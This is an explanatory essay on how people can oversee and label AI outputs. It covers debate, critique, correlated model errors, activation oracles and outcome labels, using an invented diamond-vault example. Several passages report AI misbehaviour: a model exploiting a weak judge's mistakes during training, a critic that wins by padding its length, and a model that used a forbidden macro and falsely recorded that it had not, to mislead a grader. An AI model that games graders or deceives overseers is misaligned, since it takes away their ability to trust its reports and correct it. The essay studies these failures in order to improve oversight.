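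*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on problems where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

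Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

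In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for repair because a wrongly accepted solution corresponds to a wrong "yes" in the vault, the error that pushes the reporter toward the human simulator. Later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with fewer resources.

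### People judging debates

Those judges were language models, whereas Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. In each of 448 debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time.

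Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, in which a single adviser helps the judge. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for mainstream judges, because skeptical judges also improved somewhat with consultancy. The debaters could draw on sources that the judges hadn't read, so part of the benefit may have come from the information in those sources.

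Carro and her co-authors gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people. One topic was mirror life, organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness, so some of their judges faced questions somewhat similar to those about the mirrored dog. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words per turn.

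After the debate, 57.6% of the judges chose the true statement, up from 41.3%. Consultancy didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs in a domain the judge doesn't know. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and if a team retrained its mapping on these labels, about four in ten of them would be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups of judges voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's stated confidence. Letting the judges discuss the case afterward did not improve accuracy further. More confident judges were also right more often. In the pooled data from individual judges, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of the roughly one in four who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

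The researchers also used language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. Operators who want to save the labeler's time by automating the judge can't assume that debate will help a model as it helped people.

### Help on inputs where the AI is unsure

Unlike these experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) selected inputs with something like an alarm. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and people received the 280 on which it was least confident. Low confidence is a crude alarm, but this experiment is the closest match to relabeling flagged inputs.

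The flagged sentences were harder for people. Without assistance, the majority of raters was right on 71.3% of them, and the overall figures imply about 82% on the rest. This adverse selection was mild for people but much stronger for the AI, whose accuracy fell from about 92% on the other sentences to 60.5% on the flagged ones. People were therefore more accurate than the AI only on the flagged sentences.

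The team then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Without help, individual raters were right on 69.3% of the flagged sentences. Seeing the search results and quotations the AI had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a significant improvement. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

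The team also tried a short debate, in which raters saw two complete write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. It neither helped nor misled them, and they may have ignored it. Longer debates with replies might still help, but this result suggests showing the labeler the relevant commands and frames before anyone's argument about them.

Evidence had helped the raters at first, but when the researchers returned to the same pool, who by then had more practice, it no longer improved their accuracy. A display that included the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it. Operators would have to keep measuring whether assistance still helps, because a method that helps new labelers may make experienced ones less accurate.

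Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same idea on harder material, including graduate-level science questions and conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised this to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be chance. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, and there is little sign that they caught its wrong ones.

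They also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts where the model had low confidence. This seemed to help with questions about long texts but failed completely on the deception tasks. In one kind of conversation, the model split an AI's gardening advice into smaller questions, but none of them was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, in the vault, a model could divide a flagged plan into dozens of questions about lighting and ventilation, and the labeler could answer them all correctly without being asked about the diamond.

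### What debate promises in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and gave a mathematical argument for it. The idea is that two powerful debaters can break a problem into smaller and smaller parts until a judge with very limited abilities can decide the last part directly (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

In the vault, the debater defending "yes" claims that none of the 300 commands removes the diamond. It splits this into one claim about the first 150 commands and another about the rest. The opponent says which half contains the theft, and the first debater splits that half again. After at most nine rounds, a single command is left, and the labeler checks whether it removes the diamond. An opponent that knows where a theft happens can lead her to it, and if there is no theft, any command she checks will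 be harmless. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge has to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex problems.

Debate only works if the honest debater can find the flaw, the labeler is right about the last command, and training produces debaters that play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that debate theory should focus much more on learning, since a winning strategy can exist without a model learning it.

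The first of these conditions can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. Suppose they debate whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two secret primes of several hundred digits each. A well-known test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into intervals and say that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that some interval must contain one, but not which. Whichever interval it challenges, the judge will almost certainly find no factor there.

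In the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one. In the vault, the honest debater might know from the building's lower final weight that the diamond leaves, but not which of the 300 commands is responsible. If it guessed, it would lead the labeler to the right command about once in 300 debates. According to Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, this problem arose by itself in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

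One way to avoid this is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, but then people lose the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors instead change the second debater's task. A *prover* answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. An *estimator* states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a person decides whether the remaining claim is true.

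Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true and still concludes that the argument as a whole fails. Let $\hat p$ be its estimate for the subclaim the prover picks, and let $z$ be 1 if a person finds that subclaim true and 0 if not. A prover that bets "too low" receives $z-\hat p$, and one that bets "too high" receives $\hat p-z$. If the prover always bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Always betting "too high" also averages zero, so the estimator avoids losing without identifying the false subclaim.

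An honest prover now has a new problem, because the estimator can express doubt about many subclaims that are true. The protocol therefore protects honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. Let $z$ now be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and let $M(z)$ be the conclusion that follows from them. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each answer changes with a probability of at most $\epsilon$,

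$$\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\epsilon,$$

where $z'$ is the changed list. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims and each is wrong 1% of the time, the conclusion can be wrong up to 10% of the time, so $\rho$ is 10. By contrast, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of only 4, however many studies there are.

By the main theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument of depth $d$ has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. A dishonest prover's average reward is at most that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but the amount grows with $1/\eta^2$ and exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

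The vault's plan is an awkward case, because the diamond is safe only if all 300 commands are harmless. If the prover halves the list nine times, $\rho$ is 2 in each round, and an honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/2^{10}$, about a thousandth of the largest possible payoff in the last round. The error $\eta$ has to be smaller still, so the estimator needs a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors claim that their method takes less work than checking the whole argument when $\rho$ is much smaller than the number of subclaims per round, but here both are 2.

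If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is true. This is the safer mistake for the vault, because the operators lose a good plan rather than the diamond. The guarantee also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own honest argument and that the person judges the last one correctly. Three co-authors found an error in the definition of stability used in an earlier version of the theorem and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats the protocol as progress on obfuscated arguments and continues the search for protocols with provable guarantees. Elasky and his colleagues tested a simpler format, so their experiments provide little evidence about this protocol.

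### When the debaters are much better than the judge

The theory doesn't predict how often oversight succeeds at a given gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, with Elo ratings like those of chess players. In the usual Elo formula, a player rated $D$ points below the opponent wins with probability

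$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}},$$

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. In the model, a system's rating at an oversight game rises with its general capability, between one plateau where it can't play at all and another where more capability no longer helps. The researchers fitted such curves to language models playing four games, including debate and the detection of deliberately planted flaws in code.

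One proposal for large gaps is to supervise in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to work. In an invented example, one large step succeeds 30% of the time. Two steps at 60% each would both succeed 36% of the time, but four steps at 75% each would all succeed only 32% of the time. Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps under various conditions. Elasky and his co-authors report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed gap, but the rate fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

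Elasky and his co-authors cite the 2022 work on self-critique for the finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticize. Whether a labeler gains or loses as models improve depends on which effect is larger.

### Help that persuades

Help can inform a labeler, moving her toward the truth, or merely persuade her of whatever answer it supports. The consultancy sessions run by Rahman and his colleagues show that persuasion can have a large effect. Their figures imply that when the single adviser argued for the right answer, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, but when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Only about half of the judges who were right at first kept their answer after an adviser argued against it.

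If judges always responded this way, a lone adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time to match the accuracy debate produced. Jain and his colleagues' fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the sentences it flagged. The two studies used different claims and people, but the comparison suggests that an adviser good enough for ordinary inputs may still do harm on flagged ones.

Debate reduces this risk without removing it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate detective stories, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or length, or to make the judge dwell on what she had heard first. The evidence about the crime stayed the same. Among 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts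 toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also altered one side at a time, and some of the effect might cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks.

Training can teach such tricks unintentionally. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human approval can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. In their own experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdict of a weaker judge model as the reward. Eventually, the share of correct solutions fell while the reward kept rising, because the model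 was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

They then added a critic, trained to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked only slightly higher (74.7% instead of 72.6%), but it no longer declined as training continued, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than the extra two points.

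The critic needed a word limit, however. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques became longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. A critic like that in the vault would persuade the labeler to answer "no" to every flagged plan. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but sometimes kept it from explaining itself properly. Kenton and his co-authors think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers take such measures.

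A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce the right verdict from accurate statements and still let the debaters choose what else the judge learns. For example, if the debaters mention only that the ceiling hatch is used for cleaning, a labeler could correctly conclude that the diamond is safe but also believe that the hatch is harmless in general. She might then mislabel the next plan.

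### Which labeling problems assistance can address

Critique and debate help most when the labeler lacks expertise or answers too late, because in both cases the evidence already contains the answer and the labeler needs help finding it in time. They can also expose confident errors, as the mistakes found in "flawless" training data show, unless the critic makes the same mistake for the same reason.

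When the deciding fact is hidden from the labeler, argument alone can't help, because the labeler's evidence fits both answers. A debater can still suggest ways to get new evidence, such as having the operators weigh the building or open the hatch. If nobody can run such a check, the labeler has to trust what the debaters say. A labeler who lacks the relevant knowledge has a similar problem. A classifier that recognizes race in a chest x-ray could point to the pixels it uses, but a radiologist who sees nothing meaningful in them couldn't judge whether it was right.

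A good label from an assisted labeler adds correct information that the mapping lacked. But like a label from the vault's engineers, it can't rule out a reporter that simulates the labeler, in this case a person who has heard a debate. Such a reporter would still be wrong about plans that defeat the debaters or mislead the judge.

An open concept is different because no fact is missing. Two models could debate whether the company's AI served its shareholders by making the teddy bears, but Armstrong suspects that people's verdict on such a case depends on which analogy they hear first, so the order of the speeches might decide the debate. If it did, retraining on the verdict would teach the mapping a label that a different order could have changed. Debaters can still report which facts people would want to know and suggest narrower questions with clear answers, but people have to decide what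 the concept should mean.

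## When the AI that explains a flagged input has the same faulty concept

Critique and debate help a labeler only if the models assisting her can tell a theft from a cleaning job. The alarm gives her a reason to doubt that they can, because it fired when the AI system's concept of "the diamond is in the vault" may not apply to the flagged plan. If she asks the same system to explain the plan, its answer will rely on the same concept.

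### How an honest explanation confirms a fault

Suppose that in every training scene, whatever looked like a diamond from all camera angles really was the diamond. The AI's concept of "the diamond" therefore covers anything on the pedestal that looks right from every angle. The search finds a plan in which an arm lifts the stone, drops it through a hatch and puts a replica in its place. The alarm fires, and the labeler can't follow the commands, so she asks the AI what the arm is doing. It answers that the arm lifts the diamond and that the diamond is back on the pedestal a second later. This answer is true under the AI's concept, so the AI isn't lying. She labels the plan "yes", and the operators retrain the mapping on her answer.

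The mapping already answered "yes", so her label hardly changes it. But a human label now supports that answer, and if the operators add the scene to the trusted set, the alarm becomes less likely to fire on the next swap.

How much her "yes" is worth as evidence depends on the ratio

$$L=\frac{P(\text{she answers ``yes''}\mid\text{diamond})}{P(\text{she answers ``yes''}\mid\text{replica})}.$$

If the AI describes both scenes in the same way and the labeler repeats its description, $L$ is 1, and a thousand such labels are no more informative than one. This is the reverse of a human simulator, which copies a person. For the labels to be informative, something in the procedure has to respond to the diamond itself.

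Deception would make this worse in one respect. The honest system might correctly answer a question that avoids the faulty concept, such as whether the stone now on the pedestal is the same piece of matter as this morning's. A deceptive system would lie in response to that question too, because a true answer would expose its first lie. But a system has to represent the swap somewhere to lie about it, so a tool that examines its internal states has something to find, which may not be the case if the system is honestly mistaken.

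### Where the fault lies

If only the mapping has failed, the predictor still represents the replica as a replica, and asking in a different way may recover the right answer. Something similar happened with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that some of these oracles tend to answer "No" to any question. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers measured how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" on each example, the AUROC was 0.83, so the oracle's output contained a good deal of information that its answers didn't convey.

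If a model's picture of the world is wrong, an accurate report of that picture will be wrong too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. A tool that turns activations into text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's native language was Russian. The researchers could see that the prompt gave little reason to think so. They suspected faulty training data, and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. The vault's labeler, by contrast, can't tell whether the AI's account of the arm is mistaken, so she needs evidence from outside the model.

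An explanation can also be true in the AI's sense of a word and false in the labeler's. Suppose the AI uses "secure" for any state in which all the sensors give normal readings. It can then represent a theft correctly and still report that the vault is secure. The AI has the information the labeler needs, as it does when only the mapping has failed, but she first has to notice that it means something else by "secure", and the two meanings agree in every scene she can judge. Sometimes the labeler has no word for the AI's concept. An AI that tracks bacteria can tell a person who has never heard of germs that Alice is sick, but not much about why.

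Operators can use the predictor's forecast of what a scale under the pedestal would show after the plan to help locate the fault. Suppose the diamond weighs 20 grams and the replica, a cubic zirconia of the same size, weighs about 32. If the forecast is 32 grams but the AI's explanation is that the diamond is in place, the predictor represents the swap, and the fault lies in the mapping or in the wording of the explanation. A forecast of 20 grams is harder to interpret, because the diamond may be there, the predictor may be wrong, or the thief may have matched the weight.

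### Two explainers that are wrong together

An obvious precaution is to ask a second AI. Suppose two explainers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly on 10% of inputs. Both are wrong on only 1% of inputs if their errors are independent, but on 10% if they always fail together.

| Chance that the second is wrong when the first is | Both wrong | They agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
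| 10% (independent) | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 6% | 92% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The explainers agree more often as the second opinion becomes less useful, so frequent agreement is a reason for concern rather than reassurance.

Two explainers can be wrong on the same inputs even if neither has learned anything from the other. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each explainer is wrong on 55% of those and on 5% of the rest, which again makes 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 3.25% of all inputs, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. About 93% of these shared errors are on the hard inputs. If the alarm tends to fire on hard inputs, the labeler will tend to seek a second opinion on the inputs where both explainers are most likely to be wrong.

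Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of real models are. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, their measure comes down to

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The pair in the middle row of the table agrees on 92% of inputs, against an expected 82%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.56. The full version also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

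The team then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%.

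Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. They note that their findings are correlational. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

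Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. (These figures don't belong in the first column of the table because they measure how often wrong answers match, not how often two models fail together.) Models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The vault example has the same circularity, but here a second model takes the labeler's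 place.

Adding more models to the panel doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. So when a single model disagrees with the rest, operators shouldn't discard its answer but can treat it as a reason to look for evidence that would settle the matter.

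Mixing different models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models made joint failures less common, but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. It argues that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models fail independently, since companies train on overlapping public data, and that developers should measure how often models fail together and repeat the measurement after every update. Goel and colleagues' training experiments suggest that this effort is worthwhile for repair. Stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more when the two had made different mistakes. An explainer that is slightly less accurate but fails on different inputs may therefore be the better source of labels.

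Different sensors might provide more independence than different companies. The proponents in the debate about the mirrored dog hoped that predictors trained on different sensors would fail independently. A critic replied that even infinitely many different predictors, each with a 99% guarantee that a "yes" is correct, can have a combined guarantee of only 99%. He added that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, if only because the same laws of physics produce both. How much this matters depends on what the sensors measure. A replica with the diamond's exact shape would fool both a camera and a lidar because both respond to its surface. A scale could also be fooled, but it would take a different trick.

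### Testing the explanation in the vault

An explanation is more useful if it implies something the labeler can check without the AI's help. The AI's claim that the arm puts the diamond back implies that the same stone leaves the pedestal and returns. She can put a marked piece of glass on the pedestal, run the arm's commands and look for the mark. Suppose she would find the mark 98% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Finding it then multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by almost 20, so if she started at 50%, she should be about 95% confident.

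The test has to be more likely to pass under one of the two possibilities than under the other. The prediction "The camera will show a diamond afterward" doesn't qualify, because it comes true whether or not the arm makes the swap. An AI with the faulty concept might offer that prediction in good faith, and a deceptive AI would choose it on purpose, so someone other than the AI should choose the test. Operators also can't rehearse every plan, because a plan that responds to a thief's movements may behave differently when there is no thief.

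The labeler could instead ask for raw evidence. In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, the selected search results helped raters more than the AI's reasoning and verdict did. But selecting evidence also requires a concept of what is relevant. An AI whose concept doesn't distinguish the stone from its replica has no basis for selecting the half second in which they change places. If the labeler looks at 10 of the 300 commands at random, she has a 3% chance of seeing the one that opens the hatch. A fixed rule would be better, such as showing her every command issued while the picture is white or the pedestal is out of view. New sensors also provide raw evidence, unless the AI designed them and only the AI can interpret their readings.

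### Turning internal states into text

Activation oracles might let operators ask about the AI's internal states directly instead of relying on its own account. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. The oracle identified a hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best existing interpretability method, and a secret word in 21%, compared with 4%. The team also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models named a fact such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. These models had learned only a few narrow behaviors, and the researchers write that the method still needs tests on more realistic models.

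Later oracles make up fewer details. Bauer and colleagues report that the score on their test for made-up details rose from 68.8% to 84.6% over a series of changes to the training. Strengthening the input from the activations accounted for about six points of the rise. They write that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items got an answer. Repeated sampling also can't remove a consistent error, because it compares an oracle only with itself. If an oracle took every replica for a diamond, all ten samples would agree and the wrong answer would be kept.

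*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that many of the oracles' apparent successes may come from reconstructing and paraphrasing the text near an activation. In the vault example, an oracle that does this would describe what the camera shows, which the labeler already knows.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the explaining AI has the same fault as the model it explains. Researchers usually build an oracle from a normal model and then use it on a copy with a planted quirk, but this team built oracles from models that already had the quirk. One small model had a preference for Italian food and another had a fixation on military submarines. The oracle built from the Italian-food model rarely detected that preference in any of the models that shared it, though it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle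 built from a normal model did. The reverse was true of the submarine oracle. Oracles built from larger models that hid a secret word also did much worse than a normal oracle on their own model's word.

Their tentative explanation is that the activations for a prompt $p$ are roughly a constant part plus a part that depends on the prompt,

$$h(p)\approx\mu+\delta(p).$$

The oracle is trained to answer questions about the prompt, so it learns to ignore anything, including a quirk, that is present in all the training examples but that no training answer mentions. An oracle built from the vault's AI might ignore a faulty concept of the diamond in the same way, although such a fault differs from a taste for Italian food. Operators could build the oracle from an earlier version of the AI without the fault, if they have one, but there may be no such version if the fault developed gradually during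 training. The experiment used small models with strong quirks, which its researchers call a worst case.

The tool that drew attention to the Russian answers instead uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions because, as Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

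Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model leaves out of its answers. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task where the instructions forbade it, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. But such descriptions also contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce this. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighboring positions in the text are more often true. The researchers learned this by comparing claims with the input, which they couldn't do for claims about what the model was thinking.

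They did test whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. In one experiment, they took the description of a model's activations as it was about to finish a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted the edit back into activations and added it to the model's state. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. This is evidence about what the model represents, which is useful if the mapping has failed or the model is hiding something, but it doesn't show whether the representation is correct.

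Reconstruction can't reveal a shared faulty concept either. If both copies inherited a concept of "diamond" that includes replicas, the description "the diamond is on the pedestal" could produce an accurate reconstruction and earn a high reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That makes a private code unlikely, but the test wouldn't expose an overly broad concept, because the translation would keep it.

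### Teaching people the AI's concept

People could also learn the AI's concept themselves and then judge the input with it. Chess suggests this is possible. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that top grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation because they study with engines, though they still can't fully understand many of the engines' moves. Schut and colleagues (2023) tried a more direct approach, extracting concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and showing grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions involving the same concepts.

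Chess players have good reason to accept an engine's verdict because it beats everyone, but the vault's AI has no such record on flagged plans. Suppose a labeler studies the AI's examples of "the diamond is in the vault" and perfectly learns its faulty concept, which counts replicas as diamonds. She then takes a test of 40 new scenes, 10 of which the operators staged with replicas. She scores 40 if the AI grades the test, which shows that she learned its concept. She scores 30 if the operators grade it, which shows that the concept is wrong. A course that used only the AI's answers would teach a labeler to accept replicas she might otherwise have objected to.

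New words could prevent some of this confusion. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people coin words for machine concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't fit. The operators might use "camera-diamond" for anything that looks right from every angle and keep "diamond" for the stone. When the AI reported that the camera-diamond was in place, the labeler would know she still had to ask about the diamond. But somebody first has to discover that the two concepts differ, and the scenes that would reveal the difference are the ones she has trouble judging.

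Carter expects the gap between human and machine concepts to grow, and he wants a "translation layer" between them, with AI systems designed to explain findings rather than make them. If developers built such a system from the model it explains, they could reintroduce the problem that Fornasiere and colleagues found. But people don't always need the explanation. Millions of people take metformin, a diabetes drug in use for over 70 years, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors rely on it because of a long series of experiments and clinical trials.

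## Waiting for outcomes instead of asking for a judgment

The vault's operators could judge a flagged plan by its results, as doctors judged metformin. They would store the commands, the video and the predictor's internal state, then carry out the plan cautiously or not at all. Later they would record what happened and use it as the label. Nobody has to understand the plan to produce this *outcome label*, so it can supply an answer when the guard, the engineers and the assisting AI all fail to give one.

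Waiting for outcomes works only under several conditions, however. Somebody must be able to observe the outcome, and it must result from the plan. If the diamond disappears a month later, a different plan may have removed it. A bad outcome must be tolerable, because the operators find out about it by letting it happen. The label must arrive while similar plans are still coming up. Finally, the outcome must be evidence about the diamond and not just about the camera. A week of reassuring footage could meet all the other conditions and fail this one.

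### Labels from biopsies and later mammograms

Breast screening already uses outcome labels. Leibig and colleagues, whose system referred uncertain mammograms to radiologists, counted an exam as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it. They generally counted an exam as normal only if a follow-up screening at least 24 months later was also clear. Cancer labels can therefore arrive soon after the exam, while normal labels generally take at least two years. A team that retrained after six months on the labels it had would see many cancers and hardly any confirmed normal exams.

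Cancers that screening misses also take time to appear. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which waited for outcomes, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read every exam. In the other group, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of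 AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The interval cancer results had to wait for two years of follow-up, which the last participants completed by December 2025, and appeared in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
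| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result rules out an increase above 18%. So AI-supported reading isn't much worse than having two radiologists read everything, and it reduced the reading workload by 44%. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, highlights the 12% reduction in interval cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

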